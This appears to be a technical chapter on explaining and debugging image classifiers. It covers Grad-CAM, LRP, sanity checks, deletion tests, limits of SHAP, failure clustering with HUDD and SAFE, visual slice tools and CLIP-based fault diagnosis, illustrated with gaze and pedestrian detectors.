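Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which compute a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each map records where in the image a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM combines the maps from one late layer into a heatmap. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, set out the calculation in two steps:

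αₖ = average over all cells of ∂y/∂Fₖ

heatmap = max(0, Σ αₖ × Fₖ)

The first step finds a weight αₖ for each feature map Fₖ, using the derivative ∂y/∂Fₖ, which measures how much a small increase in one cell of the map would raise y, the network's raw score for the class. The second step multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and sets negative values to zero. The software then enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the image.

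Suppose two maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.3. At a cell where their values are 2 and 1, the heatmap shows 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7. Where the values are 2 and 4, the sum is −0.2 but the heatmap shows zero, so evidence against the class looks the same as no evidence.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and works back to the pixels. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

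Rⱼ = Σₖ [aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ] × Rₖ

Rₖ is the relevance of neuron k, aⱼ is the output of neuron j in the layer before, and wⱼₖ is the weight of the connection between them. If a neuron with a relevance of 0.8 received weighted inputs of 3 and 1 from two neurons, it passes back relevances of 0.6 and 0.2 respectively. Practical versions add a small number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. Fahmy and colleagues use LRP on the gaze network and group the resulting heatmaps to look for causes of failure.

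LRP implicitly compares every neuron with a baseline of zero, as Lundberg and Lee note. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, report that in one common type of network the ε version of LRP multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that pixel. The equivalence holds if the network has no constant terms. If zero stands for black, a black pixel then scores zero even if the network depends on its being black. This would be a serious drawback for a network that has to find a dark pupil.

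### Finding shortcuts in Covid-19 X-ray models

The study of Covid-19 models that Grote describes shows how heatmaps can help in an audit. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee at the University of Washington published it in 2021. They suspected that the models had learned to recognise an X-ray's source, because in some collections all the positive images came from one source and all the negative ones from another.

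The university's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) reports that the team trained networks in the same way as the published models. The networks performed well on held-out images from the original sources, but their accuracy fell by half on images from other hospitals. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the audit covered hundreds of models and thousands of X-rays.

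The researchers could tell from the drop that something was wrong, but not what it was. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image. They treated these as leads and tested them by altering the images. They trained another kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative, and the altered images usually changed the original models' answers. They also swapped the written markers between positive and negative X-rays, which confirmed that the models depended on them. Janizek warned that a model can appear to behave well on a few X-rays and that its problems become clear only over many.

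A heatmap would be less useful for a shortcut that has no specific location in the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each test a data set for one property, such as sharpness. If such a classifier can separate positive from negative images, a model trained on those images could use the same property. The classifiers detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open data set that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three data sets that medical professionals had curated. Engineers can run this check before training a model.

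### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' markings

Radiologists can mark where a disease appears on an X-ray, so researchers can measure how well a heatmap matches those marks. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2022) tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM and LRP, on ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists marked the images to provide the reference, and three others marked the same images to show how closely experts agree.

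Saporta and colleagues used two measures, overlap and hit rate. Overlap is the area two markings share divided by the total area they cover. The hit rate is the proportion of images in which the heatmap's highest point falls inside the reference marking. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but on average its overlap was 26.6% worse than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4% worse. It did especially badly on findings that were small or complex in shape. One reason may be its coarse resolution. The software stretches a grid of 14 by 14 cells over an image of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, so each cell is about 140 pixels wide.

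The network's accuracy was a poor indicator of the quality of its heatmaps. It detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but the heatmap's highest point fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases.

Saporta and colleagues explain why a poor match between a heatmap and radiologists' markings is hard to interpret. The network may be using the wrong part of the image, in which case the heatmap is a useful warning. The network may instead be using the right part while the heatmap is wrong, in which case an engineer could reject a good model. Both could also be wrong. Comparing the heatmap with the markings cannot separate these cases, because it does not test which parts of the image the network depends on.

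A close match between a heatmap and expert markings can also be misleading, because some findings nearly always appear in the same place, as Qiu (2026) points out in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*. Qiu drew a box around the highlighted area and moved it elsewhere without changing its size, for instance to the centre of the image. For an enlarged heart, a box in a fixed position counted as correct every time under a lenient threshold. Grad-CAM and a related method beat the moved boxes on only two to four of seven findings in one data set and two of eight in another. Radiologists beat the moved boxes on four to seven. Engineers who report how often heatmaps match expert markings should include such a control.

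### Randomising the model's weights

A first check on a heatmap's faithfulness is to test whether it depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues did this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that stays the same cannot be explaining it.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided Backpropagation, which ignores negative gradients on the way back to the pixels, failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. The pictures from these two methods hardly changed and resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects in a photograph without a trained model.

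Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, gave less clear results. In one example, the outline of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, although scores had switched between positive and negative almost at random. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that LRP also kept the bird's outline. Changes in sign are easy to miss by eye, so engineers should compare the scores numerically.

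Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Their gradients and Grad-CAM heatmaps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the correct labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image, even though the networks had learned nothing connecting those parts with the correct label.

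The outcome for one network does not carry over to another. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) found that the amount of change varied between detectors and recommends testing every combination of model and method separately. This matters for the pedestrian detector because most published tests use classifiers. A heatmap can also pass the test and still highlight the wrong region, since the test only checks whether the heatmap depends on the weights.

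### Deleting the highlighted input

If the highlighted region determines the output, removing it should change the output more than removing another region of the same size. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) describes the usual way to test this. In a deletion test, the software removes patches from highest score to lowest and records the network's confidence after each step. If the heatmap is faithful, the confidence should fall quickly, which gives a small area under the confidence curve. In an insertion test, the software starts from an empty image and restores the patches in the same order, and the confidence should rise quickly if the heatmap is faithful.

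Poolpol and colleagues tried several ways of removing patches from breast MRI scans given to a transformer that classifies them. This type of network processes an image as a sequence of patches and can skip some of them entirely. The table shows the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) for two of the methods they tested and for patches removed in random order.

| Way of removing a patch | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
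|---|---|---|---|
| Paint it black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| Use the lowest intensity in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Paint it white | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Skip it in the computation | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

Both methods look hardly better than chance with black patches, but much better than chance when the network skips the patches. Poolpol and colleagues think that extreme values such as black disturb the network wherever they appear, because they lie outside the range of real scans. A developer who tried only black patches might discard a useful method. The network was correct on only 57% of the test scans, so the ranking may differ for stronger models, but the choice of filling affects the results enough that engineers should try more than one.

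The deletion test can also disagree with a comparison against expert markings. Akter and colleagues worked with 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients and used a training procedure that rewards heatmaps for staying consistent when an image is flipped or cropped. The heatmap's highest point fell inside the tumour in 36.0% of scans, versus 27.2% after ordinary training. The insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a third measure stayed at 0.57.

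The heatmaps had moved closer to what doctors would mark, but had not clearly become more faithful to the model. Earlier research had shown that a model can predict the tumour type in this data set partly from information outside the tumour. A faithful heatmap for such a model should highlight some of that information, which would lower its score against the doctors' markings.

### Comparing methods

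Engineers can run several attribution methods on the same output and check whether the results agree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% had come across conflicting explanations in their daily work. Without a principled way to decide which explanation to trust, practitioners can easily choose the one that matches their expectations.

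Which methods agree depends on the network. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, measured how strongly each method's heatmaps concentrated on the chest and correlated these measurements between methods. A correlation of 1 would mean that two methods ranked the images identically on this measure.

| Methods compared | Convolutional network | Transformer |
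|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and SHAP | 0.66 to 0.79 | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| Grad-CAM and LIME | 0.06 to 0.45 | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| LIME and SHAP | 0.06 to 0.45 | 0.51 to 0.62 |

The ranges cover several hospitals, and some cover two pairs of methods together. An engineer who trusted whichever two methods agreed would choose Grad-CAM and SHAP for the first network but LIME and SHAP for the second.

Two attribution methods can disagree and both be correct, because they measure different things. SHAP divides the difference between the model's output and a baseline among the features, while Grad-CAM uses the effect of tiny changes in one layer. Agreement is also weak evidence that the methods are correct, since they can share a flaw. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that their explanations agree. Users would then see fewer conflicting explanations, but engineers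 could no longer treat agreement as an independent check.

Some instability comes from the data, not the method. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning they vary together. Suppose that image brightness and contrast nearly always rise and fall together. One training run may produce a pedestrian detector that relies mainly on brightness, and the next an equally accurate one that relies mainly on contrast. A ranking that stays the same for both detectors misdescribes at least one of them. The only way to keep the ranking both faithful and stable is to leave the order of the two features open. If a new feature ranks first after retraining, engineers should therefore check whether it is closely related to the old one before they look for another cause.

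### Planting a false cue

Randomisation and deletion tests do not show whether an explanation would reveal a fault that nobody suspects. Researchers test this by planting faults, such as false cues in the training data. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models on such data and confirmed that the models relied on the planted cues. They tested three kinds of explanation: feature attributions, explanations based on human concepts, and explanations based on the training examples that most influenced an output.

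None of the three methods was effective when the user did not know in advance what cue to look for. They were worst at revealing cues that are hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Feature attributions also raised false alarms, suggesting that a model relied on a planted cue when it did not. A heatmap that highlights a suspicious mark therefore does not prove that the model uses it.

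A related paper, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, and it proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation do this. Neither paper establishes how well a given method would work on a given model, so a manufacturer that wants to rely on heatmaps has to run its own trial.

For the gaze detector, the engineers could add a faint bright spot to the corner of most training images labelled "top left" and train one network on these images and another on the originals. They should first remove the spot from test images to confirm that only the first network depends on it. They can then compute heatmaps for both networks and count how often the spot stands out. They need the second network to measure the rate of false alarms. The trial should also include a cue without a location, such as a slight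 change in contrast, since heatmaps are likely to miss it.

### What SHAP cannot establish about a model

Engineers often want to know what would happen if a feature changed slightly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large family of methods cannot reliably answer this question. The theorem applies to methods that have two properties:

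- They are complete, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline.
- They are linear. If a model merely adds up a separate function of each feature, the score for one feature depends only on that feature's function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Completeness causes trouble even when a model has only one input, such as the angle of the driver's head. Suppose the model's output is 0.6 at 20 degrees and averages 0.4 over the baseline. Completeness then fixes the score at 0.2, whether turning the head further would increase the output or decrease it, because the score depends on outputs far from 20 degrees as well as on the output there.

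Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same thing can happen with any number of features. For any two ways a model might behave near an input, they can construct two models that behave in those ways but receive the same score, so a user who sees only the score cannot tell them apart. In the worst case, the user's success rate on models with one behaviour plus their success rate on models with the other cannot exceed 100%, which is the total expected from a coin toss.

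The theorem has two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and some of the baseline must lie outside the range the user asks about. Second, the models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet the second assumption. Linear models do not, and SHAP describes them correctly.

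Since the theorem concerns the worst case, trained networks might be easier to explain in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight data sets and using feature attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image experiments are weaker evidence about how people use heatmaps, because they treated every pixel as a separate feature, while an engineer would usually ask about a whole region. The theorem, however, also covers groups of features.

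SHAP values still divide the difference from the baseline as the formula requires, but the theorem shows that a score of zero does not prove that a feature has no effect. The theorem does not apply to Grad-CAM, which does not satisfy completeness.

Engineers can answer the question more directly by changing the feature and running the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes if the output can't change faster than the input. About 20,000 runs give a 90% chance of detecting whether changing ten features by up to 5% can shift the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. For a single feature, their formula gives a 92% chance after five runs. The number of runs needed grows steeply with the number of features, so attributions are still useful for choosing which features to test.

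### What a plausible heatmap lets an engineer conclude

A doctor or engineer might infer that a diagnosis is probably right if its heatmap passes the randomisation test and highlights the lungs in a chest X-ray. Chapagai and colleagues tested this inference with two networks, a convolutional network and a transformer. They used X-rays from the American hospital that had supplied the networks' training data, another American hospital, and a pair of hospitals in Vietnam. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding.

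They measured plausibility as the share of the attribution that fell on the chest, divided by the share of the image that the chest covers. They then used AUC to measure how well this ratio separated correct from incorrect positive results. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The table shows the results for the convolutional network's Grad-CAM heatmaps.

| Hospital | AUC of heatmap plausibility | AUC of the network's own confidence |
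|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Second American hospital | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hospitals in Vietnam | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Adding heatmap plausibility to a confidence-based error detector never raised the AUC by more than 0.011. It made the detector worse in Vietnam, because more plausible heatmaps were associated with fewer errors there but with slightly more errors at the training hospital. Heatmaps shifted between hospitals, which might help staff notice that conditions have changed, but the direction of the shift varied with the finding and the network.

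The measure is crude because it records only whether a heatmap falls on the chest, while a radiologist might notice that the heatmap highlights the wrong part of a lung. Studies that ask clinicians to rate heatmaps often can't establish whether they would notice such mistakes, because the studies leave out images that the model misclassified. In *PulmoX-Net*, for example, clinicians rated the plausibility of heatmaps at 4.39 out of 5 on average, but all 100 heatmaps came from images that the network had classified correctly. These ratings don't show whether heatmaps for misclassified images would have looked less plausible.

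A plausible heatmap alone therefore supports few conclusions. If it highlights the pupil in a photograph from the gaze detector, the engineer knows only that one method, with one group of settings, gave the pupil a high score. If removing the pupil changes the output much more than removing other regions of the same size, and this holds for several ways of filling the gap, the engineer can conclude that the network depends on the pupil in that photograph. The network's output may still be wrong. The network may also depend on the shadow beside the nose, and the engineer has to remove the shadow separately to check.

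To support a claim about all drivers, the engineers would have to repeat the shadow removal on photographs that represent the stated use. They could then report how often removing the shadow changes the answer, and an assessor could check that figure without looking at a heatmap.

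## Finding the causes of failures with clusters and visual tools

Engineers can remove a shadow from a photograph to test whether it caused a failure, but often they don't yet have a cause in mind. The gaze network misclassified 5,371 held-out images, and an engineer looking through them one by one could easily miss what a few dozen have in common. Software can sort the failed images into root-cause clusters, display them in ways that bring out patterns, or describe them in words. Engineers still have to test the possible causes they find this way.

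### How HUDD groups failed images

Fahmy and colleagues developed HUDD, short for Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs (deep neural networks), for IEE's in-car monitoring systems. "Unsupervised" means that nobody tells the software in advance what the causes are. The method assumes that when a network fails on two images for the same reason, much the same neurons will have contributed to both wrong answers. It has seven steps:

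1. For each failed test image, the software computes heatmaps of the network's internal layers with layer-wise relevance propagation. It then groups images that have similar heatmaps.
2. Engineers look at a few images from each cluster and name what they have in common.
3. They collect or simulate a large set of new images.
4. The software selects the new images whose heatmaps are closest to those in the clusters.
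5. Engineers label only the selected images.
6. The software duplicates images from the smaller clusters until all clusters are the same size, so that retraining also covers rare causes.
7. Engineers retrain the network on the original training images and the selected ones together.

An internal heatmap is a table of relevance scores. The eighth layer of the gaze network, for example, has 169 × 256 = 43,264 of them. The software rescales the scores in each layer to a common range and computes the distance between two images a and b as

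d(a, b) = √(Σ (Hₐ − H_b)²),

where Hₐ and H_b are the rescaled scores and the sum runs over the whole layer. With 5,371 failed images, there are about 14.4 million pairs to compare in every layer.

Clustering starts with each image in its own cluster. The software repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union least increases the variation within clusters. It chooses the number of clusters beyond which further splitting would barely tighten them, and keeps the results from the network layer with the tightest clusters. This first step took between 40 minutes and 14 hours per network in the experiments, so engineers can run it overnight.

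In some of the gaze network's clusters the pupil was barely visible, and in others the gaze was close to the boundary between two classes. One cluster contained eyes looking straight ahead, a direction for which the network has no class. Fahmy, Pastore and Briand (2022), in *HUDD*, a paper on the software itself, distinguish four kinds of cause:

- borderline cases, such as a gaze angle near a class boundary;
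- gaps in the training images, such as faces turned left with the eyes looking right;
- missing classes, such as the eyes looking straight ahead;
- limits of the simulator, which draws some unlikely head positions.

Retraining can help with borderline cases and gaps in the training images, but this cluster comes from a fault in the requirements. The network has no "middle centre" class, and extra images cannot teach it that answer until engineers add the class.

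### Testing whether a cluster shares a cause

Besides the gaze angle, the simulator records the other settings behind each image, such as the opening of the eyelid and the position of the head. Fahmy and colleagues used these records to check the clusters. If the images in a cluster share a cause, at least one setting should vary much less within the cluster than among all the failed images. They measured this as a reduction in variance:

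reduction = 1 − (variance within the cluster) / (variance among all failed images).

Suppose the horizontal head angles of all failed images are spread evenly between 160 and 220 degrees, so their variance is 60²/12 = 300. If the angles in one cluster are spread evenly between 160 and 172 degrees, their variance is 12²/12 = 12, and the reduction is 1 − 12/300 = 96%. An engineer who opened this cluster would see heads turned far to one side.

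Every cluster from the gaze network had at least one setting with a reduction of 50% or more, and 93% had one with a reduction of 90% or more. The drowsiness-detection network did worse, with 57% of its clusters reaching the 50% threshold and 29% reaching the 90% threshold.

Fahmy and colleagues also applied a stricter test. They listed values at which they expected failures, such as the angles that separate two gaze classes, and counted the clusters whose average was close to one of them. Thirteen of 15 gaze clusters (16 by their count elsewhere) passed, as did 15 of 17 for a network that classifies head positions and eight of 14 for drowsiness. The two head-position clusters that failed contained faces with visible white teeth, which did not appear in the training images. Nobody had listed teeth, so these clusters show that the method can reveal possible causes of failure that people did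 not anticipate.

Variance can also fall by chance in a small cluster. In a random group of five images, the variance of a given setting will be less than half its usual value about one time in four. With ten unrelated settings, about 95% of such groups would have at least one setting that the images appear to share. This matters for clusters of a handful of images, but not for the gaze network's clusters, which contain 336 images on average.

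A more general limitation is that the formula compares failed images only with other failed images. Even if every image in a cluster shows dim light, dim light may not have caused the failures. Engineers need to know how often the network fails in dim light and in other light. If it misclassifies 4% of images in both cases, they should look for another cause.

### How much inspection the clusters save

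Fahmy and colleagues assume that an engineer needs to look at five images from each cluster. For the gaze network's 16 clusters, that is 80 images, or 1.49% of the 5,371 failures. The table gives the same calculation for all six networks they tried, along with the accuracy before and after retraining.

| Network's task | Failed images | Clusters | Share to inspect | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Lead over best alternative (points) |
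|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 1.49% | 95.95% | 96.23% | 0.43 |
| Drowsiness | 506 | 14 | 13.83% | 88.03% | 94.41% | 2.08 |
| Head position | 1,580 | 17 | 5.38% | 44.07% | 68.13% | 1.40 |
| Facial landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 22.84% | 44.99% | 75.23% | 1.40 |
| Eyeglasses | 838 | 14 | 8.35% | 84.12% | 97.04% | 0.37 |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 4.31% | 81.65% | 93.03% | 0.30 |

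The shares in the table are calculated. Nobody timed engineers working with and without the clusters, and Fahmy and colleagues left a user study for later. If engineers needed 20 images per cluster, the share for facial landmarks would rise from 23% to 91%.

Some evidence for the figure of five comes from a test of SAFE, a successor to HUDD described in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction and Clustering* (2022). Nineteen doctoral students looked at images from a SAFE cluster and chose from a list what the images had in common. With five images, 89% chose correctly, compared with 84% for ten and 74% for fifteen. For clusters from the gaze network, the figures were 80%, 88% and 67%. With so few participants, the differences could easily be due to chance, but more images did not clearly help. The task was easier than an engineer's because the correct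 cause was on the list. Without the list, participants might have needed more images to notice a cause such as white teeth, or might have missed it entirely.

Comparing the method with inspecting every failed image also overstates its benefit, since an engineer could instead look at 80 failures chosen at random. A random sample would reveal the common causes but could miss the rare ones. If a cause accounts for 1% of the failures, the chance that none of the 80 images shows it is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. If the same cause has its own cluster, the engineer will see five examples. The clusters are therefore most valuable for rare causes, if the software gives those causes their own clusters.

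### What retraining gained

Retraining raised accuracy most in the network that locates facial landmarks, by 30.24 percentage points. Most of this gain came from the new images rather than the clusters. Fahmy and colleagues also retrained each network on the same number of new images chosen at random, and the landmark network still gained 28.84 points. HUDD outperformed the better of two simpler ways of choosing images by 0.30 to 2.08 points.

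For the gaze network, the software selected 1,615 of 72,500 new images. Accuracy rose by 0.28 percentage points, or about 370 fewer errors on the 132,630 test images. Accuracy fell slightly with the simpler selection methods.

These figures probably favour HUDD a little, because it selected new images by their similarity to failures in the test set, and Fahmy and colleagues then measured accuracy on the same test set. The simpler methods did not use those failures. An assessor would want the comparison repeated on images not used in the selection.

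### Comparing ways of forming clusters

SAFE passes each image that caused a failure through a separate network, trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, and clusters the images by the visual features that this network extracts. It does not use the internals of the network under test. Its clusters can take any shape, whereas HUDD's tend to be compact.

On the gaze network, SAFE produced clusters for 92% of the values at which the researchers expected failures (the median of ten runs), and HUDD for 71%. The summary of the original HUDD paper states that the method identified all the distinct causes, and this later result from the same research group corrects that claim. In one comparison, HUDD had no cluster for heads turned fully to the left, although Fahmy and colleagues had named turned heads as a danger that average accuracy can hide.

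Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, compared 99 combinations of feature extraction, data reduction and clustering algorithm. To know the right answers, they planted the causes of failure. They took images on which a network was correct and altered them until it failed, for example by adding blur, darkness, sunglasses or a hand across the face. They then used two measures:

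- Purity is the share of a cluster's images that have its most common planted cause.
- Coverage is the share of planted causes for which some cluster has a purity of at least 90%.

The best all-round combination used features from VGG-16, a network trained on everyday photographs. It compressed them with the UMAP algorithm and grouped them with DBSCAN, which treats densely packed regions as clusters. Averaged over six networks, its purity was 94.3% and its coverage 96.7%. Among combinations that did not adapt the feature extractor to the task, median purity was 80% for those based on networks like VGG-16 and 65% for those based on heatmaps or autoencoders (networks that learn to compress and reconstruct images).

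Attaoui and colleagues suggest that heatmaps did poorly because blur, noise and darkness affect every pixel, while a heatmap mainly shows which parts of the image most influenced the network's output. If one blurred face has a shadow on the mouth and another has a shadow on the eyes, the network may respond to different regions in each, and the two images will then fall into different clusters even though blur caused both failures.

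Rare causes were harder for every method. When a cause accounted for less than 18% of the failures, coverage fell from 100% to 85% for the best combination, and from 86% to 51% for a combination using K-means, a common algorithm that tends to produce clusters of similar size. A safety engineer may be looking for a much rarer cause, one behind only 1% of failures.

The planted causes were mostly easy to see, and each altered image had only one. Real failures may result from subtler combinations, such as a slight shadow and an unusual head position. Clustering by appearance groups images that look alike whether or not the network responds to what they share, while heatmaps reflect the network's own computation. Engineers could cluster by both appearance and heatmap, then check whether the images in each cluster failed for the same reason.

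A person still has to look at the images in a cluster to identify the cause. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022) describes SEDE, which expresses the cause as limits on the simulator's settings. For the gaze detector, such a rule might be "head angle above 210 degrees and eyelid opening below 25 pixels". For each cluster, SEDE generates varied images, including some that the network gets right and some that it gets wrong, and derives limits that characterise the failures. Including the successes helps to rule out features, such as dim light, that the failing images share but that do not cause the failures. Engineers can also use the rule directly to generate more tests, but only for conditions that the simulator can render.

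### Filtering and comparing data with visual tools

Clustering software groups images automatically, whereas an interactive visual tool lets engineers group them using what they know about roads and drivers. Someone investigating the pedestrian detector might work as follows.

The engineer first filters the images by scene attributes, for instance to see every missed pedestrian at dusk who was more than 30 metres away. Many seem to be standing beside parked cars. The engineer then compares slices, which are subsets of the data that share certain attributes, and finds that the detector misses 12% of pedestrians beside parked cars and 5% elsewhere. A projection, a map on which each image is a dot and similar images lie close together, shows that many of the images with missed pedestrians are near one another. After looking at those images, the engineer forms a more precise hypothesis, that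 the detector fails when a car hides a person's legs. To test it, the engineer collects new images of people whose legs are hidden and of people in similar places whose legs are visible.

The new images are essential because a search through many slices will turn up some that look bad by chance. Suppose the detector misses 5% of pedestrians under all conditions and each slice contains 50 pedestrians. A given slice then has about a 3.8% chance of at least six misses, which is a miss rate of 12% or more. Ten attributes with two values each define 1,024 slices, so about 39 would show more than twice the normal miss rate even though none has a real problem.

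Three tools from 2020 to 2022 established much of this way of working. One is VATLD, which Liang Gou and colleagues at Bosch built for traffic-light detectors. It uses a model that learns to describe a picture of a traffic light by a few adjustable characteristics, such as the light's colour or the brightness of the background. Engineers can see which values of these characteristics are associated with poor detection and generate altered pictures that expose further weaknesses. The researchers showed that changes based on these findings made a detector more accurate and robust.

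Elena Haedecke, Michael Mock and Maram Akila designed ScrutinAI to help analysts test hypotheses. An analyst types a query about the scene, and linked charts show how the model performed on the matching images. They demonstrated the tool in a case study of pedestrian detection. SliceTeller, by Xiaoyu Zhang and colleagues, automatically searches for slices of the data where a model performs poorly. It also estimates how improving one slice would affect the others, which is useful when better detection at night might mean worse detection by day. Zhang and colleagues evaluated it in three use cases, two of them from product development.

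These demonstrations show that skilled users can find real weaknesses with such tools. None compared engineers who had the tool with engineers who did not, so they do not show how many more faults the tools help people find. The tools also depend on descriptions of the data. A query about hidden legs returns nothing unless the data records which pedestrians' legs are hidden. Simulators can supply this information, but for photographs from the road it has to come from another source.

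### How two-dimensional projections mislead

A projection that reduces hundreds of features to two dimensions cannot preserve all the distances between images. For example, four images can all differ from one another by the same amount, but at most three points on a page can be equally far apart. If the software places the four images at the corners of a square, the diagonals are 41% longer than the sides, so two pairs of images wrongly look less similar than the others. With 256 features, as many as 257 images can be equally far apart.

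Dots can also lie close together even when their images differ. If the map mostly reflects head position and lighting, images of an open eye and a closed eye may appear at the same spot. An engineer would then see failures scattered among successes and conclude that the failures have no pattern, even though closed eyes account for all of them.

Methods such as UMAP are designed to keep each image near its closest neighbours. This can produce compact islands even where the data change gradually, so the sizes of the islands and the gaps between them mean little. Attaoui and colleagues found UMAP useful as a step before clustering. Combinations that used it with an unadapted feature extractor covered a median of 85% of the planted causes, compared with 55% for those that used another reduction method or none. But they judged the clusters against known causes, which an engineer inspecting a plot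 does not have.

It helps to draw the map several times with different settings and ignore islands that do not recur. Before naming an island, the engineer should also check the distances between its images in the original feature space and look at a random sample of them. Failure rates should come from counting images in a slice, because the density of dots on the map does not measure them.

### Describing failures with vision-language models

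Vision-language models can supply the missing descriptions of photographs. CLIP, a widely used example, was trained on many captioned images. It converts an image or a phrase into a list of numbers, with similar lists for images and phrases that match. Engineers can therefore measure how well "a person behind a parked car" fits each photograph without labelling any by hand.

In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) used CLIP to interpret another network, which sorted photographs into ten classes, such as truck, ship and frog. They divided this network into an encoder, which turns pixels into features, and a head, which turns features into a class. They then fitted a linear map from the encoder's features to CLIP's.

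With this map, they can test whether the encoder represents an image as closer to "wheels" than to "ears". They repeat the test for every pair of 18 concepts and show the results in an 18 by 18 grid, where each cell gives the share of images for which one concept scores higher than another. They call the grid a semantic heatmap, although it does not colour parts of an image as other heatmaps do. Subtracting the grid for correctly classified trucks from the grid for misclassified ones shows which concepts the network represents differently when it fails.

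The map also helps to locate a fault. Suppose that CLIP recognises a ship, but the network predicts "dog". If CLIP's classifier still recognises a ship in the translated features, the encoder probably kept the relevant information and the head is at fault. If it now predicts "frog", the encoder probably lost that information. The network misclassified 163 of 5,000 test images. CLIP classified 145 of these correctly, and Hu and colleagues attributed 61 of those errors to the encoder and 84 to the head. They could not diagnose the remaining 18, because CLIP misclassified them too.

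They checked the method by planting faults, replacing some of the network's weights with random numbers.

| Location of the planted fault | Errors attributed to the encoder | Errors attributed to the head |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout the encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
| Head | 101 | 4,571 |
| One late block of the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |

The method attributed more than 90% of the errors to the right part when the fault was in the head or spread throughout the encoder. When the fault was in a single block of the encoder, it attributed 72% of the errors to the head, so an engineer who followed that result would have retrained the wrong part.

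For trucks, the grids suggested that the encoder had trouble with wheels and text, but only eight images support this. Hu and colleagues also tried to use the grids to catch misclassified images during operation. Their summary gives a detection accuracy of about 80%. In their detailed results, the method caught 16.3% of misclassified images overall but between 50% and 100% in each class. No average of the class figures could be as low as 16.3%, so these figures are not a sound basis for a safety claim.

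Three NASA Ames researchers, two of whom also worked on this case study, propose building such methods into a larger set of tools called SemaLens (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025, *Fighting AI with AI*). SemaLens would use vision-language models to monitor image sequences, generate test images, measure which conditions a test set covers, and debug networks. In one example, a rover must keep moving along a path until it reaches a traffic cone. CLIP scores each camera image for "on the path" and "cone", and a small program checks whether the sequence of scores satisfies the requirement.

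The coverage measure could help answer the open question of which conditions a set of road photographs contains. An image would count as covering fog if its "fog" score exceeded a threshold the user sets. A low threshold would make a test set look more complete than it is, so engineers would have to check a sample of the images themselves. SemaLens is still a proposal, and Mavridou and colleagues report no evaluation.

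### Building failure categories from deployment logs

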